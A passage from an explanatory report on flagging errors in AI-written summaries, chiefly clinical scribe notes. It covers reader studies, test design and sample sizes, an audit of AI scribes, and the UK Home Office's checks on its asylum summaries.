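Flags are probably misleading readers if those who see them accept more wrong statements, or open the source less often, than those who don't. Satisfaction surveys won't reveal this problem, since the misled readers will probably say they trust the tool.

Marking only doubtful text doesn't guarantee better judgement either. In *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025), 148 IBM employees read AI-written biographies in which an average of 43 percent of the facts were wrong. After each biography, they judged whether a statement about the person was correct and could open the Wikipedia article to check. The researchers used human labels for every fact to place the marks, so the marks were as accurate as those labels.

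People who saw the doubtful facts in orange judged 66 percent of the statements correctly, compared with 78 percent for people who saw plain text. They opened Wikipedia 37 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for the plain-text group. Both differences could be due to chance, but the results show no sign that the marks helped. So many facts were in orange that the marks may have been little help in deciding what to check first.

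Two other versions hid the doubtful facts. Readers judged correctly 86 percent of the time when "[..]" replaced these facts, and 90 percent when the facts were made vague, such as by changing a move to Paris in 1950 to a move to another country in the 1950s. Both results were significantly better than with orange marks. However, people had found the errors in advance, so these texts had no known errors left. A real detector would miss some errors and hide some true facts. Vagueness also suits a biography better than a prescription, because a pharmacist could not fill one for "a moderate dose of losartan".

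### Flags that readers learn to dismiss

At the error rates in clinical notes, even a fairly good detector raises several false alarms for every real error. A reader who checks five flagged statements and finds them all correct learns to expect the same of the sixth. Dismissing it unread saves time and is usually right, so the habit is hard to break.

Gadala, Strigini and Ayton (2021), who study computer tools that alert people to possible problems, explain how a more sensitive detector can lead to worse decisions. Suppose a detector finds 60 of 100 errors and readers fix 80 percent of those, or 48. The designer then lowers the threshold so that the detector finds 90. The extra false alarms make readers impatient, and they fix only half of the flagged errors, or 45. Although recall has risen from 60 to 90 percent, 55 errors remain instead of 52.

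Doctors already override many of the drug warnings in electronic records, so they bring that habit to a new flagging tool. A high override rate is hard to interpret on its own, though, because it combines false alarms that doctors were right to override with correct warnings that were harmful to override.

Most experiments on AI text are too short to show whether readers take flags less seriously after seeing many of them. Participants in Villavicencio's and Kim's studies answered only eight questions each, while a doctor with a few flags in every note would see more than eight flags in a morning. These experiments measure first reactions to a warning, when people are most likely to take it seriously.

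False alarms also do harm because some readers believe them. In Kim's experiment, expressions of doubt appeared equally often on right and wrong answers, so half were misplaced. The table shows the share of people who answered correctly.

| Wording of the doubt | AI right, no doubt | AI right, doubt | AI wrong, no doubt | AI wrong, doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person ("I'm not sure, but...") | 92.2% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |
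| Impersonal ("It's not clear, but...") | 94.8% | 83.1% | 32.8% | 48.0% |

These figures allow an estimate of how precise the warnings must be. Impersonal doubt raised accuracy by 15.2 percentage points when the answer was wrong and lowered it by 11.7 when the answer was right, so it improves accuracy overall only if more than about 43 percent of the doubted answers are wrong. For first-person doubt, the threshold is about 26 percent. Both estimates are rough because the breakdown was exploratory. The loss should be smaller in a clinic because a doctor can settle a doubt about a dose by listening for ten seconds. These participants had to search for medical facts they didn't know. Still, a detector with 21 percent precision, like the one in the earlier clinical notes example, would fall below both thresholds.

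The clearest sign that readers have started to dismiss flags is that they reject correct ones as quickly and as often as false ones. A builder can check for this by having someone recheck a sample of dismissed flags every month. If a growing share of them mark real errors, readers have stopped checking the flagged facts.

The usual remedy is to show fewer flags and put the serious ones first. Letting readers set their own threshold may have limited benefit. Villavicencio's participants could choose how uncertain a word had to be before it was marked, but some still called the marks "visual noise", while others valued them as a guide to what needed checking.

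### Warnings that are too vague to act on

A disclaimer that is the same on every note should do little for accuracy, though the evidence is not clear-cut. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) recruited 400 people for two kinds of task: logic questions from a law school entrance test and estimates of how many beans were in a jar. Participants answered once on their own, then saw advice from GPT-4o, some of it deliberately bad, and answered again.

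A quarter of the participants saw plain advice. Another quarter also saw a fixed disclaimer, which began "Remember to verify this information". A third version put a red or pink background behind words to which the model had given a low probability. The last version gave the reasoning but left the reader to work out the answer. The table shows how often people followed advice that disagreed with their first answer to a logic question. The ratio compares the rates for good and bad advice, so 1 would mean that people followed both equally often.

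| Version | Followed helpful advice | Followed harmful advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| Unlikely words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Answer left to the reader | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

The highlights made people more cautious about harmful advice, but they also seem to have put some people off helpful advice. Only the disclaimer improved the ratio significantly. This is surprising because the same sentence appeared on good and bad advice, so readers couldn't have used it to tell which advice to reject. If the effect is real, it must have come from people thinking harder about all of the advice.

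The result is open to doubt because it was only just significant (p = 0.04), the researchers made many comparisons without adjusting for their number, and the disclaimer did not improve the ratio in the bean task. Each person also saw the disclaimer only four times. Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a fixed disclaimer and suggest that it would work best for new or occasional users, so it may work less well for a doctor who signs twenty notes a day.

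A warning can also be vague about where the problem is. Kim and colleagues compared first-person doubt, "I'm not sure, but...", with impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but...". People whose AI answers expressed no doubt got 63.9 percent of the medical questions right. Those who saw first-person doubt got 72.8 percent right, a significant improvement. Those who saw impersonal doubt got 67.9 percent right, which was not a significant improvement. The difference between the two wordings was not significant either, so the experiment doesn't establish that first-person wording is better. People who had no AI answers did at least as well as any of these groups, with 74.2 percent right, because the AI was wrong half the time.

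People's comments afterwards suggest why the wording might matter. About 21 percent of those who saw first-person doubt attributed it to the AI's limits, compared with 7 percent of those who saw impersonal doubt. The second group more often blamed a hard question or conflicting sources. A doctor who reads "dose unclear" beside the losartan line may likewise assume that the recording was muffled and that 50 mg is the best available guess. Wording the flag as "The recording has 25 mg" would rule out that assumption.

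A detector need not write its flags in the first person. In a note, "I" could mean the summariser, the detector or even the doctor who signs it. It is useful for a flag to place the fault in the machine's output, and it can do that by naming the mismatch between the summary and its source.

A builder can test whether a warning is too vague by asking a few readers what they would check because of it. If they can't name a statement and a place in the source, the warning is at most a general reminder. In the usage records, readers given a vague warning would spend the same amount of time on right and wrong statements.

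### What readers like and what makes them more accurate

Kamei's readers and the translators misjudged how much marks helped them. The table compares opinion with accuracy for the displays in this section.

| Display | What readers thought of it | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every phrase coloured by its support in the source (Do and colleagues) | The favourite in both experiments | Not measured |
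| Uncertain words in red (Villavicencio and colleagues) | Opinions divided | No reliable change |
| Unlikely words in red or pink (Bo and colleagues) | Advice seemed less accurate and less helpful | No reliable change |
| "I'm not sure, but..." (Kim and colleagues) | Less wish to use the system | 73% right, compared with 64% |
| Doubtful facts in orange (Do and Geyer) | Trust about the same as for plain text | 66% right, compared with 78% (may be chance) |

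The only display here that clearly improved accuracy also made people less keen to use the system. That may be a fair reaction, since the AI was wrong half the time.

The most detailed evidence on preferences comes from Do and colleagues, who compared marks on phrases with marks on single terms. For each size, they tried colouring every part on a scale from red to green, colouring only the poorly supported parts, and adding a numerical score to every part. In the first experiment, 53 percent of participants preferred phrases and 27 percent preferred single terms. In the second, which used longer answers, participants ranked coloured phrases above every other display. They disliked scores on single terms about as much as no marks.

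Participants rated, on a seven-point scale, how easy it was to check the answer. Coloured phrases were rated 4.74 in the first experiment, compared with 4.29 for plain text. In the second, the ratings were 5.03 and 4.81, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants in the second experiment rated checking as much harder, at 3.57, when single terms had numerical scores. One answer in that experiment had 39 marked terms, and a participant complained that the numbers made the text difficult to read. Nobody measured whether any of these displays helped people find errors.

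These ratings are still a reasonable guide to how much text a flag should cover, since a mark that readers find hard to read is unlikely to help them. A phrase such as "losartan 50 mg once daily" is short enough to show where the problem is and long enough to check on its own. Marking only "50" would be more exact, but the doctor would still have to read the rest of the phrase. Marking a whole paragraph would make the doctor check several correct statements.

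There is less evidence about colour. Six people whom Do and Geyer interviewed while designing their displays suggested different colours for doubtful and well-supported text, and one explained that orange generally signals that something is wrong. Do and colleagues warn that their own red-to-green scale is a poor choice for colour-blind readers. An underline or a small symbol would avoid that problem and would still be visible when someone prints the note in black and white.

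The hardest choice is whether to colour supported text too. Readers like it, and Do and colleagues recommend it where user preference and experience come first. For a clinic note, accuracy comes first, and the accuracy results for the students and the Accenture staff are less favourable. Do and colleagues also suggest letting readers switch off the marks on accurate terms. A safer default would be to leave those marks off and let doctors turn them on.

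Microsoft's *Uncertainty highlighting*, a page of design guidance for developers, says that marking low-probability words may reduce overreliance on AI. It also warns that such measures can backfire, and advises developers to test them in context with the system's actual users.

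## Testing a flagging system before and after release

Microsoft advises testing highlights with a system's actual users but doesn't specify how. For a clinic, the most useful test compares versions of its notes without flags, with flags and with silent corrections. The clinic also has to keep checking after release, because summarisers, detectors and doctors' habits change.

### Three versions of the same notes

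A team could follow this procedure:

1. Collect 60 AI-drafted notes with their recordings. Correct every error that two careful checkers find, then put one seeded error into each of 30 notes.
2. Run the detector on all 60 notes and save its marks. Have the silent corrector rewrite the marked statements, and save those notes too.
3. Divide the notes into three sets of 20, with ten seeded errors in each. Give every reviewer one set without flags, one with flags and one with silent corrections. Rotate the sets so that each appears equally often in each version, and vary the order.
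4. Ask the reviewers to edit and sign the notes as they would on a normal day, with the recordings available. Don't tell them how many errors there are.
5. Have people who don't know which version a reviewer saw compare the signed notes with the list of errors.

Rotating the sets prevents an easy set of notes from making flags look good. Saving the detector's marks lets the team see which errors in the plain notes would have had flags and compare how often reviewers fix those errors with and without them. However, a reviewer who has just worked with flags may read plain notes differently. If the results depend heavily on which version reviewers see first, the team should give each version to a separate group, which takes more people.

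Suppose 12 reviewers take the test, so they meet 120 errors in each version. The detector marks 72 of these and misses 48. The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

| | No flags | Flags | Silent correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, of the 72 errors the detector marks | 29 | 54 | 63 |
| Fixed, of the 48 errors the detector misses | 19 | 14 | 19 |
| Correct statements spoiled | 3 | 6 | 12 |
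| Errors left in the signed notes | 75 | 58 | 50 |
| Average time per note | 80 s | 100 s | 80 s |

The fourth row is 120, minus the errors fixed, plus the statements spoiled. A wrong dose counts as fixed only if the new dose is right. The counts in the last column combine the corrector's work with the reviewers' work, and the team should also record each separately.

A single total would leave out much of this. Notes with flags end up with 17 fewer errors than plain notes, but reviewers fixed only 14 of the unflagged errors, compared with 19 when nothing was flagged. They may have trusted the unmarked text too much. Silent correction leaves the fewest errors, but it also spoils more correct statements than any other method, and a clinic might reject it if several of those statements were doses.

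### Seeded and natural errors

By seeding summaries with known errors, the team can measure how many the detector and the reviewers miss. The team can also seed rare but dangerous mistakes, such as a doubled dose, instead of waiting months for one to occur. But seeded errors don't show which mistakes the summariser makes on its own, how often it makes them, or how many false alarms doctors will see for each real error.

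Natural errors do show this, but someone has to find them first. At the rate Asgari's team measured, reviewers would have to check about 264 notes to find 112 hallucinated sentences. A team could therefore use seeded errors to compare the three versions, and a separate batch of notes without seeded errors to estimate the error rate and the detector's precision.

Another option is to write difficult conversations and let the summariser make its own mistakes. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, audited three commercial AI scribes, programs that write notes from medical consultations. They wrote 30 of the consultations and included details that scribes tend to mishandle. Only 18 percent of the notes from these consultations had a confirmed error, compared with 43 percent for recorded British consultations between real clinicians and actors. Scripts may leave out much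 of what makes real conversation hard to summarise, even when they are written to be difficult.

### How many errors a test needs

The number of errors needed in each version depends on the difference the team wants to detect:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of errors that readers catch in two versions, and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 sets the usual 5 percent significance level, so if the flags make no difference, the test will wrongly find one about 5 percent of the time. The 0.84 sets the test's power, its chance of detecting a real difference of the expected size, at 80 percent.

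GenAudit's readers caught about 62 percent of errors without the tool and 79 percent with it. For those rates, p̄ is 0.705:

n = [1.96 × 0.645 + 0.84 × 0.634]² / 0.17² = 3.23 / 0.0289 ≈ 112

Detecting smaller differences takes many more errors. Distinguishing 70 percent from 79 percent takes about 367 errors per version. Detecting a fall from 40 to 30 percent in the share of unflagged errors that readers catch takes about 356 unflagged errors per version. The invented test had only 48, so its drop from 19 caught to 14 could easily be chance. A test can therefore be large enough to show that flags help overall but far too small to show that readers have become careless.

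The formula assumes that errors are independent. They aren't if each reader sees several, because a careful reader will catch most of them and a hurried one will miss most. If different people read each version, the team should multiply n by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of errors each reader sees and ρ measures how alike one reader's results are, from 0 for no more alike than different readers' results to 1 for all the same. With ten errors per reader and a ρ of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9. The test then needs about 213 errors per version, or 22 readers. With 40 errors per reader, it needs about 549 errors and 14 readers. However many errors each person sees, the test needs at least 12 readers per version, so recruiting more reviewers usually helps more than lengthening the test.

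The test needs fewer reviewers if each one reads all three versions, because each person's results can then be compared with and without flags. But the 30 seeded errors are also a small sample of possible errors, and adding reviewers doesn't make that sample larger.

### Why the yardstick needs testing too

All these counts depend on someone deciding which statements are wrong. This is a problem mostly for natural errors rather than seeded ones, and the audit of AI scribes shows how much the decision can affect the results.

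Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations through the three products and got 565 notes, since one product wrote two notes per consultation. The consultations involved no real patients and consisted of the 57 British recordings with actors, 45 American outpatient visits and 40 scenarios the researchers wrote.

A language model, Claude Opus 5, searched every note 12 times, 11 times for a particular kind of error and once for any other error. It proposed 13,678 candidate errors and rated 5,898 important enough to check. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then each compared these candidates with the full note and transcript. They were instructed to reject a candidate whenever they could reasonably defend the note. If they disagreed, GPT-5.4 decided.

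This process confirmed 618 findings, about one candidate in ten, in 177 notes (31.3 percent of the total). Because different searches often found the same mistake, the researchers estimate that the 618 findings represent about 265 distinct errors.

Several errors resemble those in the clinic note. One note recorded half the correct dose of paracetamol. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, but the note recorded a definite aspirin allergy. That could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

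The researchers then rechecked a fifth of the notes, which had 1,295 candidate errors, and changed only the instruction. Claude Opus 5 confirmed 9.3 percent of the candidates under the strict instruction and 79.0 percent under a lenient instruction to keep anything that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, however minor.

The results also depended on the model. With the same strict instruction, Claude Opus 5 found at least one error in 27.8 percent of the sampled notes, and GPT-5.5 did so in 54.8 percent. With the lenient instruction, Claude Opus 5 found at least one error in 96.5 percent.

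The 1,295 candidates resemble a detector's output. If a vendor had shown them to doctors as flags, it could have reported a precision of either 9 percent or 79 percent for the same flags. Much of the gap came from matters of judgement. For text under the wrong heading, the share of candidates confirmed rose from 4 percent under the strict process to 89 percent under the lenient instruction.

Using one marking rule for every version makes a comparison fairer, but the result can still depend on which rule is used. Under the strict process, the share of candidates confirmed was 4.5 times as high for one product as for another. Under the lenient instruction, the largest ratio between products was only 1.2, and two products swapped ranks. A team should therefore write its marking rule before the test and report the main results under a stricter and a looser version of that rule. If flags look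 better under only one of them, the team needs to examine the disputed cases before deciding anything.

### What two clinicians added

Two clinicians checked separate samples without knowing the models' verdicts. One, a physician who co-wrote the study, upheld 20 of 21 confirmed findings. The other, who had no part in the study, upheld all 12 confirmed findings in the second sample. These results suggest that most of the 618 findings were real errors, though the samples were small.

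The samples also contained 13 candidates that the models had rated important but rejected, and the clinicians judged all 13 to be errors. The strict process evidently discarded some mistakes that doctors would want to fix, so the figure of one note in three is probably too low by their standards.

The clinicians accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw. The researchers acknowledge that this could mean either that nearly all the items were real errors or that clinicians tend to agree when asked to check a suspected error. A team can test this by mixing in flagged items it knows are correct, such as a dose that matches the recording. It should also have two people judge some of the same items to measure how often they agree, which the audit did not do.

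A model that checks a detector's flags should preferably come from a different developer, because two copies of the same model may overlook the same errors. Checking flags, however accurately, can't reveal errors that the detector missed. To find those, someone has to compare complete notes with their recordings.

### Comparing drafts with signed notes

Some checking of this kind is already a requirement in England. According to Fox and colleagues, NHS England's guidance tells organisations that adopt AI scribes to get the supplier's error rate and to audit their notes on an ongoing basis. The simplest way to start is to keep each first draft, its flags and the version the doctor signed. A program can then sort the statements into four groups:

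| | Doctor changed it | Doctor left it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | A fixed error or a spoiled correct statement | A false alarm or an error the doctor left in |
| Not flagged | An error the detector missed or a change of style | Usually correct, with an unknown number of errors |

The program should separate changes to doses, names, causes and negations from changes to layout. Someone then has to check a sample from each group against the recording, because reviewers may edit text that was already correct or sign a draft that still contains errors, as the missed abbreviations in the paediatric trial showed.

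When a doctor leaves a flagged statement unchanged, the tool should record whether the doctor dismissed the flag or signed without responding to it, whether they opened the source, and how long the check took. It is also useful to let the doctor choose from two or three reasons for leaving the statement unchanged. "The recording supports this" suggests a false alarm, while "I know this from elsewhere" may mean that the flag was right but the doctor had information the recording lacked, as with the allergy line.

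Developers who want to train the detector on reviewers' dismissals should recheck them first, because mistaken dismissals would train it to ignore real errors.

### Sampling text without flags

The table's last group is the largest and the easiest to neglect, and edits can't show how many errors it contains. Suppose a clinic's notes contain 30,000 statements in a month. The detector flags 1,000, and checks suggest that 250 of those flags are right. The clinic then randomly samples 600 of the other 29,000 statements, and a reviewer finds 6 that are wrong.

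That is 1 percent, so the detector probably missed about 290 errors. Its recall is about

250 / (250 + 290) = 46 percent

With only 6 errors in the sample, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 29 to 65 percent. To estimate it more precisely, the clinic could combine several months of samples, or check more doses and allergy lines than other statements and adjust for that when calculating the overall rate. Even if 300 randomly chosen doses are all correct, as many as 1 percent of doses could still be wrong.

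Sampling single statements can't reveal omissions, so some checks have to start from a complete recording. The clinic should also repeat a short version of the reader test whenever the vendor changes the summariser or the detector. It may have to ask the vendor for notice of these changes. Fox and colleagues couldn't get version numbers for the three products they audited, so they could only record the dates of the notes.

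### The Home Office's asylum summaries

The British Home Office, which decides asylum claims, has used both a full check and a sampling check on AI summaries. Its tool summarises interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more, for the caseworkers who decide the claims. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a 2024 pilot in which technical specialists checked every summary before a caseworker saw it. They removed 9 percent for inaccuracies or missing information.

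In a survey with only 26 responses, 23 percent of caseworkers, or about six people, were not fully confident in the summaries. Caseworkers with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, and a sample of their decisions was about as good as the comparison group's. But because the specialists had already removed the summaries they found faulty, the pilot provides little evidence about how caseworkers handle bad ones. The evaluation recommended continuous monitoring in the early stages of any wider rollout.

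The tool went to all asylum caseworkers in April 2026. Open Rights Group, a British organisation that campaigns against AI in immigration decisions, reports in *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* that sampling since then has found a higher error rate than the pilot did. The group also criticises the Home Office for checking only about 0.3 percent of summaries between April and July and for having no plans for an independent audit.

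The figures come from the group's full report and the Home Office's replies to freedom of information requests. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* gives a failure rate of 22 percent among 203 summaries at the first review. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, gives 139 passes and 45 failures, which leaves 19 summaries unaccounted for. Summaries that failed or raised concerns went to a second review, where 30 of 56 failed (15 percent of the original 203).

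If specialists chose the 203 summaries at random, the true failure rate would probably be between 17 and 28 percent by the first review's count, and between 11 and 20 percent by the second's. Both ranges are above the pilot's 9 percent. A random sample of 203 is about as informative for 70,000 summaries as for 7,000, so the small share checked is not the main weakness. But the sample is too small for reliable comparisons between nationalities or interpreters, and it doesn't help the people whose summaries nobody checked.

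A bigger problem is that the criteria for failure changed after the pilot. In the pilot, missing information was a reason to remove a summary. Since the rollout, a summary fails if specialists don't find it useful for getting to know the case, or if its score for factual consistency is 2 or lower. As Illingworth points out, specialists also score whether it leaves out important facts, but a poor score there can't make it fail. The two failure rates measure different things, and the newer one could leave out summaries with serious omissions. The specialists' judgements also varied. If all 45 summaries that failed the first review went to the second, at least 15 of them did not fail again.

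The Home Office says that people, not the tool, decide claims. In its *Asylum* (2026), a written answer to Parliament from April, the minister Alex Norris said caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding. A spokesperson told WIRED that the department regularly monitors its AI tools and has committed to publishing updated evaluations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026).

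Caseworkers might catch the errors if they read everything. But Illingworth objects that the 23 minutes saved came from reviewing the transcript less, so the tool saves time only to the extent that people read the summary instead. The pilot summaries also had no references to the transcript, so a caseworker who doubted a statement had to search for the passage. An inbox for reporting bad summaries received seven reports in four months, far fewer than the sampling results would suggest if caseworkers noticed and reported most faults. To find out how many they notice, the Home Office could put known errors into summaries of mock interviews and see which ones caseworkers correct.
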